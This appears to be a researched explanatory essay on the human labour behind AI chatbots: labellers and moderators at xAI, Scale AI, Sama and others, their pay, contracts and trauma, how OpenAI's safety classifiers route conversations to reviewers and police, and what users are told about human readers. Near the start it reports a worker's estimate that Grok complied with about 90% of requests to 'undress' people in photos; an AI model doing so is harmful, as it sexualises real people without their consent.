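The same label can teach a model to avoid sexual material or to produce it. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (2026), a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the purpose changed while workers were on the job at xAI, Musk's AI company. xAI at first advised several teams to skip sexual material so that its chatbot Grok would not learn to make it, but it had changed the rule by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator said they were told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person often came across requests to "undress" someone in a photo and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

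xAI's human data team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs. In the spring of 2025 employees on the team received a waiver that asked them to accept work with violent and sexual content, and warned that it might traumatise them. A human resources note later told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Team members then had to listen to sexual conversations between users and Grok, including some that people had held with the chatbot in their Tesla cars.

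Business Insider interviewed 30 current and former xAI workers in 2025. Twelve of them had encountered sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*. Workers on Project Rabbit transcribed users' explicit conversations. The interviews can't show how common such exposure was across the whole workforce, because people who had seen disturbing material may have been more willing to talk. Some of the abuse material was AI-generated, and one former worker, quoted in Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* (2025), said that it "actually made me sick".

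Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. Musk has said he is not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. His statement and the workers' accounts could both be true, because users can upload pictures made elsewhere or ask for images that Grok refuses to make, and workers still have to review those pictures and requests.

### Crime-scene pictures and Scale AI's reply

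Some data workers spend a long time on images that a moderator could reject at a glance. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told Rojas about annotating crime-scene photographs, which models need to write autopsy reports. He had to zoom in on the wounds and outline them. He said that he had to look at dead bodies all day and that nobody provided mental health support. Kanyugi is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a group of about 800 workers in Nairobi, so he also speaks as a campaigner.

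Scale AI would not comment on the lawsuits but acknowledged that some of its work includes sensitive content. It said that it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. It also said that its pay meets or exceeds the minimum wage wherever it operates.

Kanyugi criticises pay at Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, but Rojas does not name the company behind the crime-scene work, so Scale AI's list of safeguards may not apply to it. The lawsuits concern Scale AI directly, and the plaintiffs' claim that the company lacked adequate safeguards contradicts its reply. The right to stop a task also helps workers less if they are paid by the task, since they presumably lose the money for it.

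Among the companies that buy such work, Anthropic said it requires subcontractors to follow rules on the wellbeing of workers who deal with sensitive content. OpenAI said it has strict workplace safety rules and takes action when a subcontractor breaks them. Microsoft and Meta declined to discuss their relationships with Scale AI. None of the replies Rojas quotes includes a figure for how often a company has checked compliance with these rules or found a breach.

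### From a score to a police report

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT over several evenings that his former boss ruined his life, and then asks what time the office car park empties. No single message breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several. The company looks for them with classifiers, reasoning models, lists of forbidden terms and hash-matching. If a classifier scored the man's conversation 0.82 for violence, and the threshold for human review were a hypothetical 0.70, the conversation would go into a queue for review.

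The classifier can also act without a person. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training. It acknowledged that some content gets past the block, usually because the classifier underestimates how severe it is, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. A block stops only that reply, and a reviewer decides what to do about the user.

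The reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. If the man turns out to be writing a crime novel, the reviewer can dismiss the case or give it a low priority. If he has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI closes his account and any others he holds, and tries to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. OpenAI's description includes no formal warning short of a ban, though a company could send one first.

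Investigators look more closely at cases that suggest serious real-world harm and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that a threat to others is imminent and credible. In 2026 it added that its criteria are flexible, because a user may never state the target, means and timing. This flexibility lets reviewers report someone who asks about a car park without stating a plan, but it also makes it easier to report someone who was only angry.

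OpenAI handles threats of self-harm differently from threats to others. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026 it could notify the parents of a teenager whose linked account showed signs of acute distress, after a reviewer had looked at the case. It was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

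US companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Tangermann writes that NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported such cases while xAI filed none for that year. xAI may have found nothing, or it may not have been looking. Because report counts depend partly on how hard companies look, a company with weak detection can seem cleaner than one that searches thoroughly.

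### How the filter sets the reviewer's day

A filter's threshold affects what share of the conversations it flags are harmful. In an invented example, 0.04% of 10 million conversations, or 4,000, are harmful. A loose filter catches 90% of these but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 3,600 harmful conversations and 49,980 harmless ones, so 6.7% of the 53,580 flagged conversations are harmful.

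Raising the threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.05%. This stricter filter flags only 7,798 conversations, 36% of them harmful, but it misses 1,200 harmful conversations, compared with 400 for the loose filter. The last column of the table shows a better classifier, which has the same false alarm rate as the strict filter but a recall of 90%.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter | Better classifier |
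|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 3,600 | 2,800 | 3,600 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 49,980 | 4,998 | 4,998 |
| Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | 6.7% | 36% | 42% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Shifts needed, at 500 reviews each | 107 | 16 | 17 |
| Harmful conversations per shift | 34 | 180 | 209 |

A more precise filter needs fewer reviewers but exposes each one to more harmful material. With the loose filter, about one in 15 conversations a reviewer sees is harmful, and many of the others are misunderstood jokes or homework. With the strict filter, more than one in three is harmful. Reviewers have the worst shifts with the better classifier, even though it does what a company would want.

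With the better classifier, the company could choose to use some of the labour it saves to halve each reviewer's load to 250 conversations. It would then need about 34 shifts, still less than a third of the 107 needed with the loose filter, and each reviewer would see about 105 harmful conversations instead of 209.

At 500 reviews in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has less than a minute for each, which is enough for an image or a short exchange. The review OpenAI describes must take longer, because it includes the surrounding conversation and past behaviour. At 50 reviews a shift, reviewing the loose filter's flags would take 1,072 shifts and the strict filter's 156. Each reviewer would see about 3 harmful conversations a shift with the loose filter and 18 with the strict one, but would have to read them closely and decide whether to call the police.

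The real volumes are much larger. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had only one conversation a week. At 500 reviews a shift and five shifts a week, the loose filter would require about 2,600 reviewers and the strict one about 370. OpenAI's "small team" could not read that many conversations, even though it handles only threats to others. So either the company's real filters are much stricter than these, other software sorts the flagged conversations before people see them, or many go unread. Outsiders can't tell which, because the descriptions above include no recall, false alarm rate or queue length.

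### What companies tell users about human readers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all acknowledge that people may read or hear what users say to their AI products. They differ in how clearly they say that some of those people work for other companies.

OpenAI states on a help page that authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may read users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It says it logs all access. Google's notice is the clearest of the five. It tells users that reviewers include people from its service providers, and warns them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

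Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that only a small number of personnel involved in model training can see the data, and only after the company has separated it from the user's identity. xAI (2025) says that "a limited number of our authorized personnel" may review conversations with Grok. Meta (2025) says that a team of "vetted and trained personnel" listens to recordings of voice conversations on its Quest headsets after the company changes the pitch.

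| Company | Who may read or listen | What a user can turn off | What can continue anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff and service providers | Use of chats to improve models | Review for abuse, support and legal reasons |
| Anthropic | A small number of staff | Use of chats to improve models | Use of flagged chats to enforce rules and improve safety models |
| Google | Reviewers, including service providers' | Review to improve services | Review to protect Google, its users and the public |
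| Meta (Quest voice only) | Vetted reviewers | Storage and review of voice recordings | Storage of text transcripts, unless the user deletes them |
| xAI | A limited number of authorised personnel | Use of chats for training | Review for security, misuse and legal reasons |

Even if a user opts out of training, a person may still read a chat that a filter flags. Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes their activity. Rating an answer in Gemini may also share the user's last 24 hours of chats with reviewers.

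Defaults matter because few people change them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who switch the setting on. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), however, described the company's 2025 policy change as using conversations for training unless the user opts out. Users who accepted the new terms without reading them may not know that the setting is on. HAI's researchers also found that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models, and that some offer no way to opt out.

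### What contractors see of the users

A conversation can still identify the user after the username is removed. On Project Lily, a summary of the user's "memories" sometimes appears above the prompt, and Cox found that it can describe what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. OpenAI acknowledges that its privacy filter can miss unusual identifiers, especially in short texts with little context.

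*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot repeatedly came across personal data, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and that two of them saw selfies users had sent. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it intentionally limits the personal information contractors see and has rules for handling whatever they encounter. It also said that contractors may access certain personal information on projects to personalise its AI. Some of what the workers described was therefore probably not a leak, since the project needed the data.

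Many users do not know that people may read their conversations. A person who works on ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. xAI workers said the same about Grok users, and some felt that they were eavesdropping. Users unknowingly share private information with reviewers, who can't reply even when a user seems to need help.

When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. After the article came out, it pointed to a help page that discloses this, but users have to look for the page. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that the company misled them about their privacy.

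Constantin argues that European law already settles the main point. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. On that reading, OpenAI would have to tell users about the contractors even if it removed usernames. But the case concerned an EU banking authority that had passed comments to a consultancy, and a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's help page and privacy policy gave users enough notice.

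Whether to let users opt out is a harder question for safety review, because a user who is planning violence has an obvious reason to do so. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI explained in 2025 that it might pass such conversations to the police. In the example with invented rates, the loose filter sends 49,980 harmless conversations to reviewers, and the strict one sends 4,998. If reviewers wrongly condemned 1% of these, the loose filter would lead to about 500 unjustified bans or reports and the strict one to about 50. A higher threshold protects users' privacy, but it makes the reviewers' shifts grimmer and lets more harmful conversations go unnoticed.

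### The footage from Meta's smart glasses

Some of the people reviewers see have never used the product. Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant, record whoever is in front of the wearer. In early 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa revealed that workers in Nairobi were watching and labelling such footage from around the world. The workers were at Sama, the outsourcing firm that had earlier supplied OpenAI's Kenyan labellers.

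The Kenyan news site HapaKenya writes that the annotators reported seeing people in the bathroom and in intimate moments, pornography, bank card details, and conversations about crime and violence. According to Inshorts' *What does Meta's privacy policy say as workers claim they saw recordings*, the footage also showed users undressing.

This differs from reading flagged conversations in two ways. Reviewers expect something bad when they open a flagged chat, but an annotator who has just labelled a street or a kitchen may find a naked stranger in the next clip. Chatbot users can also decide what to type, whereas the stranger may be the wearer's partner or a guest, who never agreed to any terms and has no setting to turn off.

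Meta's privacy policy, as Inshorts quotes it, says the company will in some cases review users' interactions with its AI, and that this review "may be automated or manual". A careful reader could infer that a person might watch a recording, but not that the person might work for a contractor in another country. Meta had told Fortune the year before that it intentionally limits the personal information contractors see, though it was describing work on training data in general. That assurance is hard to reconcile with contractors seeing bank cards and bathroom visits, unless the limits failed or did not cover the glasses.

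Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March 2026 that the office had opened an investigation on its own initiative. More than 150 organisations signed a letter in support. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract. HapaKenya reports speculation that Meta was retreating from the scandal, while Sama attributed the job losses to changes in its client's programmes.

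## Who employs the workers, what they are paid and what they sign

The 1,108 people whom Sama made redundant were its own employees, not Meta's. In much moderation and labelling work, the client writes the rules and agrees a price with an outsourcing firm, which sets the wages and targets and provides any counselling. Workers can complain to the firm, which may have little power over the rules or the price. Du and Okolo add that some companies use the uncertainty about who is responsible to avoid answering for working conditions.

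Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union for staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The staffing firms often hire people as temps without paid holidays, or as contractors with neither paid holidays nor sick pay. The report suggests that GlobalLogic may use this arrangement to make the firms bid against each other on labour costs.

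A gig platform sets the rate for each task, may set a time limit and can suspend a worker's account, though on paper it is not the worker's employer.

### OpenAI's project at Sama

The best-documented example of such a chain is Sama's labeling work for OpenAI in Kenya between November 2021 and March 2022. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. OpenAI used the labels to help remove toxic text from training data and to build a toxic text detector, which it later put into ChatGPT.

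In late 2021 the companies signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one for each subject. Rowe (2023), in *It's destroyed me completely*, reported that 51 people worked on the OpenAI account. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

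| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What to label | OpenAI |
| Price | OpenAI and Sama, who agreed on $12.50 an hour |
| Passages per shift | Sama (OpenAI says it set no productivity targets) |
| Wages and bonuses | Sama |
| Counselling | Sama (OpenAI says it understood that one-to-one sessions were available) |
| Ending the project early | Sama |

This split could leave labellers without guidance. In March 2022 one labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim resisted at first and later seemed to take part. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

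### What a passage paid

The most junior labellers, called agents, earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2. Sama disputed these figures and said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range.

Sama and the employees disagree much more about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The table uses the lowest hourly pay in each account.

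| | Workers' account, 150 passages | Workers' account, 250 passages | Sama's account, 70 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 3.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Take-home pay per shift | $11.88 | $11.88 | $13.14 |
| Take-home pay per passage | 7.9 cents | 4.8 cents | 18.8 cents |
| OpenAI's price per passage | 75 cents | 45 cents | $1.61 |

A worker at the top of Sama's range, $3.74 an hour, would have earned 48 cents a passage, ten times the lowest figure in the workers' account. Most of the difference comes from the number of passages.

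If the average passage had 500 words, an adult who reads 240 words a minute would need roughly nine hours to read 250 passages, which leaves no time to choose labels. So 250 is plausible only if most passages were short or people skimmed. Reading 150 passages would take a little over five hours, and 70 would take about two and a half.

The size of the project is another way to check these figures. OpenAI told Perrigo that the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end, because Sama cancelled them early. At $12.50 an hour, that would cover 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. Workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 to 330,000 at the employees' figure of 150 to 250. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. This is not conclusive, because several people may have labelled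 each passage, and the employees described what Sama expected of them, which they may not always have managed.

### Where the rest of the $12.50 went

OpenAI's price was $12.50 an hour, six to nine times the $1.32 to $2 that workers took home. If OpenAI's $150,000 paid for 12,000 hours of labelling, the workers would have taken home between $16,000 and $24,000 of it. CBS News later saw documents with the same $12.50 rate.

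Sama replied that the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, salaries and benefits for the labellers, and the analysts and team leaders who worked with them. This is a fair reason not to treat the whole difference as profit. Income tax also explains some of the gap, since the workers' figures are after tax. But Sama did not break down these costs in its reply, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining $126,000 or more went on supervision and offices and how much was left over.

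### The bonus for explicit material

Sama paid agents a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. The salary and bonus together came to about $240, or roughly $1.32 an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts.

BigDATAwire reported that Sama gave higher figures after Perrigo's article appeared. The company said it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month, which it described as more than double Kenya's minimum wage and above the living wage. The two sets of figures may be compatible, since a $70 bonus, worth about 8,600 shillings at the exchange rate Perrigo used, would raise an agent's pay to 29,600 shillings, within Sama's range.

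The bonus made up 29% of the $240. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any work without penalty. But if agents who opted out lost the bonus, as agents did when the project ended, refusing to read about child abuse would have cost them more than a quarter of their pay.

### The dispute over counselling

All four employees told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. They could attend sessions with "wellness" counsellors, but all four said these were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones.

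Sama called it "incorrect" that only group sessions were available, and said employees could have individual and group sessions with licensed therapists who were accessible at any time. That contradicts the worker's account of being refused individual sessions. Sessions could still have been rare, as workers complained, because their targets may have kept them from attending. Attendance records might have resolved this, but Sama's reply to Perrigo included none. The moderators in Rowe's article also said that the company had not adequately warned them about the texts and that psychological support was inadequate or missing.

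OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health. It had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content, and gave sensitive material to specially trained workers. Its statement does not mention checking whether Sama did so.

### The 1,400 images and the cancellation

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, in which its staff collected sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images. According to a billing document, some were categorized as "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Others were "C3", which includes rape, bestiality and sexual slavery, or "V3", which covers graphic death and injury. OpenAI paid $787.50 for the batch, or about 56 cents an image. That is exactly 63 hours at $12.50, so the companies may have used the same hourly rate, which would mean about 22 images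 an hour.

Some of this material is illegal under US law. Sama said its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to some illegal categories only after work had begun. According to Sama, its East African team raised the problem with executives, who immediately ended the pilot and gave notice that they would end the text contracts too. Sama dismissed the people who had dealt with OpenAI, saying they had not vetted the request properly.

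OpenAI at first confirmed that the images it received included C4. It then said that it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it could not confirm what the files contained because it had not opened them. Sama and OpenAI each blame the other's communications, and the instructions are not public. Even if OpenAI never wanted the images, someone at Sama still had to find them and sort them into categories.

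Four employees said their managers gave another reason for the cancellation, Perrigo's investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook, which TIME had published on 14 February. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The image pilot took place the same month, so the dates fit both explanations, and both may be true.

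Sama told the labellers in late February that it did not want to expose them to such content again. One of them recalled the team answering, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Sama moved most of them to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. Sama delivered the last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and text work. It did not renew a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. The company said it would concentrate on labelling images and video for computer vision. Its annotators still saw disturbing material when they later watched footage from Meta's glasses.

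### The contracts that workers recovered

Perrigo's account relies on leaked documents. In a newer study, *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), workers got the documents by requesting them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The law also applies to some people outside Europe, if the organisation has an establishment in the EU or moves personal data into or out of it. The researchers argued that an employment contract is personal data, so a moderator in Africa could ask for one.

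Five workers took part as co-researchers. Three had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing company, and two had worked for Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands. Each first asked whether the company held data about them and then sent a detailed request. If the company withheld something, they sent up to three reminders, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights. The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

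Sama and Teleperformance initially answered the workers' data requests by saying that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR, but gave way at least partly when the workers insisted. Teleperformance required workers to use an online form that did not let them request access and a portable copy together, and once sent a broken link. It offered payslips through a website, but two of the three workers no longer had a login and the third could not download them. Of the five workers, three eventually received a contract, one an appointment letter, and one neither. Only the two from Sama got their NDAs, and one of them had to ask again because the page with clauses 4 to 11 was missing.

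The job titles did not match the work. Teleperformance had hired two of the workers as "customer service representatives". One of them was told during hiring that the job was only translation, but moderated content and trained new staff. At Sama, the words "content moderator" appeared in an offer letter and a contract extension, but not in the main contract. One Sama worker's description of duties, which included resolving inquiries "empathetically", mentioned reports of abusive content but not the kinds of material or the psychological risk. James Oyange, a co-author of the study, told Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, that he took his job expecting to work in a call centre.

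A misleading job title deprives workers of the chance to refuse the job beforehand, even if they soon learn what it is. Tighanimine and colleagues point out that it may also make it harder for them to claim the breaks or trauma counselling that moderators should get.

The contracts also gave the companies a lot of freedom:

- **Length.** One Teleperformance contract lasted three months and another a year. One Sama worker had a year's contract, which the company renewed twice for a year, then for one week, and then for three months.
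- **Hours.** Teleperformance could ask for extra hours beyond a 45- to 48-hour week. Sama's contract required work at other times "as may be necessary" without additional pay.
- **Pay.** The two Teleperformance salaries were 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month. Sama paid its moderators 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000, but for one of them these figures appeared only in the offer letter.
- **Targets.** Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of gross monthly salary for meeting targets, which the contracts did not specify. Some workers said that they met their targets and never received a bonus.

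Short contracts, such as the week-long renewal, can put pressure on workers because a manager can let a contract run out instead of dismissing someone who complains. One of the workers said that for this reason raising concerns had no effect and risked termination.

Sama's NDAs lasted for five years after the contract ended. They defined confidential information to include information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. This could cover working hours, tasks and performance standards, which workers would need to discuss to form a union. Sama could ask a court to order someone to stop talking, as well as claim money. An NDA can legitimately protect the users' private messages and unreleased client products that labellers handle, but it does not need to cover a worker's own hours to do so.

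Five people from two companies are too few to show what is typical, and Tighanimine and colleagues do not claim that their findings are typical. The participants were not a random sample, because they had spoken publicly about their working conditions and were organising a moderators' union. They moderated social media, and one also worked in a call centre, so none of the contracts is known to concern a chatbot. But the wording comes from the companies' own documents, which makes it harder to dispute than what people say in interviews.

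### Gig platforms and American workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care.

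| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors seem to earn much more per hour than part-time employees, but the hourly rate leaves out some of their work. More than half of the contractors (56%) said they were not paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Across the whole sample, 53% were not paid for the tests they had to pass to qualify for tasks. US law also does not guarantee contractors a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries.

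Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker with the median pay and hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would lower that worker's pay from $15 to $13.59 an hour, and eight would lower it to $11.76. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their own effective rate, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point.

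Time limits can leave workers unpaid for some or all of the time they spend on a task. A Telus rater described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If the rater took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. On Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, one red-teamer had two hours to make a model produce a bad answer and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Under this rule, red-teamers become more likely to earn nothing as models get safer and harder to break.

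AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports similar complaints about Outlier from workers in Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany. One worker in Portugal estimated earning around $4 an hour after counting unpaid training and meetings, and one in the US estimated less than $5. Scale AI says it pays at least the minimum wage everywhere, but that claim may not count the unpaid time.

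Platforms can also cut off a worker's income without explaining why. In the US survey, 31% of respondents said an employer or platform had suspended them, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for breaking unspecified "community guidelines" and was reinstated only because a friendly manager intervened.

Seventy percent of the US workers surveyed said their employer had also asked them to sign a form consenting to sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health services, and 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive content.

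These percentages probably overstate the problems somewhat. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members and spread it through social media and workers' networks, where people with complaints may be more likely to respond. Many respondents valued choosing their hours and working from home, especially the 34% who had a disability, and wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. A survey by the labour rights group Equidem, which Du and Okolo cite, also found unpaid overtime and withheld pay among data workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya.

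### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each category is worth two points, and a company must earn the first to get the second. For pay, the first point requires the local minimum wage and the second a living wage. Fairwork awards a point only if there is enough evidence, so a low score can mean that evidence was missing.

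Fairwork (2023) rated 15 online work platforms and gave three of them 5 out of 10. The other twelve scored 3 or lower, and four of those scored zero.

Sama invited Fairwork in early 2023 to assess its offices in Kenya and Uganda. For *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 46 people, including current staff whom Sama had invited to take part and others whom the researchers found without Sama's knowledge. Sama had stopped doing content moderation by then, so its scores mostly reflect ordinary labelling, such as marking objects in pictures.

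The researchers at first found no evidence that Sama met any of the ten standards. Many workers had one- or three-month contracts, some of them for years. Workers described unpaid overtime to meet targets. One reported weeks of 60 hours or more, and another said the daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800. Sama's senior managers said they had not known how widespread one-month contracts were. They promised 24 changes, including paid overtime, longer contracts and a living wage, which meant raises of up to 15% for about 4,000 people, and Sama's score then rose to 5.

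| | 2023, before the promises | 2023, after the promises | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 promises. Sama had agreed to take part but did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey all its staff. The researchers interviewed 32 workers, whom they found through unions, other contacts and a public appeal. Sama made another 22 changes or commitments during this assessment, such as counting compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time.

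The drop from 5 to 3 does not necessarily mean conditions got worse. Fairwork found some improvements, such as contracts that now lasted as long as the client's project. Fairwork counted promises in its 2023 score, but in 2025 it counted only practices already in place and promises that had led to real improvements. The people interviewed also came through different channels in the two years.

But the workers said serious problems remained. Sama still gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years' service. Between projects it "benched" workers, leaving them to wait without pay or benefits for a contract that might not come. It paid no severance when a fixed-term contract ended. Workers said that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet. One said managers told colleagues who asked for higher pay or shorter hours, "You have a choice; you can quit."

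Sama lost the living-wage point because Fairwork found that its wage calculation left workers' dependants out of the cost of food, usually the biggest expense for poor households. Sama said it followed the Anker method, a standard way of estimating what a family needs for a decent life. In August 2025 it raised its lowest Kenyan salary from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238, which Fairwork says is still below independent estimates that include dependants.

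### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

People who defend low pay in data work usually argue that the alternatives are worse, and for Sama there is unusually good evidence on this. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, ran a randomised trial with 1,115 young people from low-income areas who had applied for the company's free ten-day training course. About 60% were unemployed at the start. The researchers randomly assigned 281 applicants to get nothing, 286 to get the training, and 548 to get the training and a referral for a job at Sama.

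After about two and a half years, people who got the training and the referral earned 37% more than those who got nothing, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. Only about half of the referred group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably much larger, perhaps double. Training without a referral produced no significant gain, so the benefit came from the job. Even people who had since left Sama earned more, although that comparison is not randomised.

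Similarly, the OpenAI labellers did not want to lose the work when it was cancelled, even though they had described it as harmful.

The trial is limited as evidence about moderation. Sama's staff at the time mostly tagged images and classified data for clients such as Google and Walmart, and the trial ended before the OpenAI project began. The main outcomes were earnings and employment, but a job that pays 37% more could still leave someone worse off if it causes lasting trauma.

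How the workers' pay compares with the minimum wage depends on which minimum is used, because Kenya sets different ones for different jobs and places. Atkin and colleagues put average entry-level pay at $301 a month, including benefits, and call this about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Perrigo compared the OpenAI labellers with a receptionist in Nairobi, whose legal minimum was $1.52 an hour. Over a month of 22 nine-hour shifts, which was typical at Sama, that comes to $301, the same as Atkin and colleagues' figure. Agents on the OpenAI project took home less than the receptionist's minimum, though some of the difference may be tax.

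| Pay | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, agents, according to workers | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour | After tax, with the explicit-content bonus |
| OpenAI project, all roles, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour | After tax |
| Nairobi receptionist, legal minimum at the time | $1.52 an hour | The legal minimum |
| Sama entry-level average in the trial | $301 a month, or about $1.52 an hour | With benefits |
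| Sama's lowest Kenyan salary, August 2025 | $238 a month, or about $1.20 an hour | Salary only |
| US data workers, median | $15 an hour | Paid hours only |

The hourly figures for monthly salaries assume 22 nine-hour shifts a month. Prices in Nairobi and the United States are very different, so the last row is a poor guide to which workers can live better on their pay.

Critics also reply that a job can be better than the alternatives and still underpaid. Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. A former worker named Wambalo disagreed and said that big technology companies had to do this business properly. If OpenAI bought about 12,000 hours of work, another dollar an hour would have cost around $12,000 before payroll taxes, or 8% of what it spent. That raise would have increased an agent's hourly pay by roughly three-quarters.

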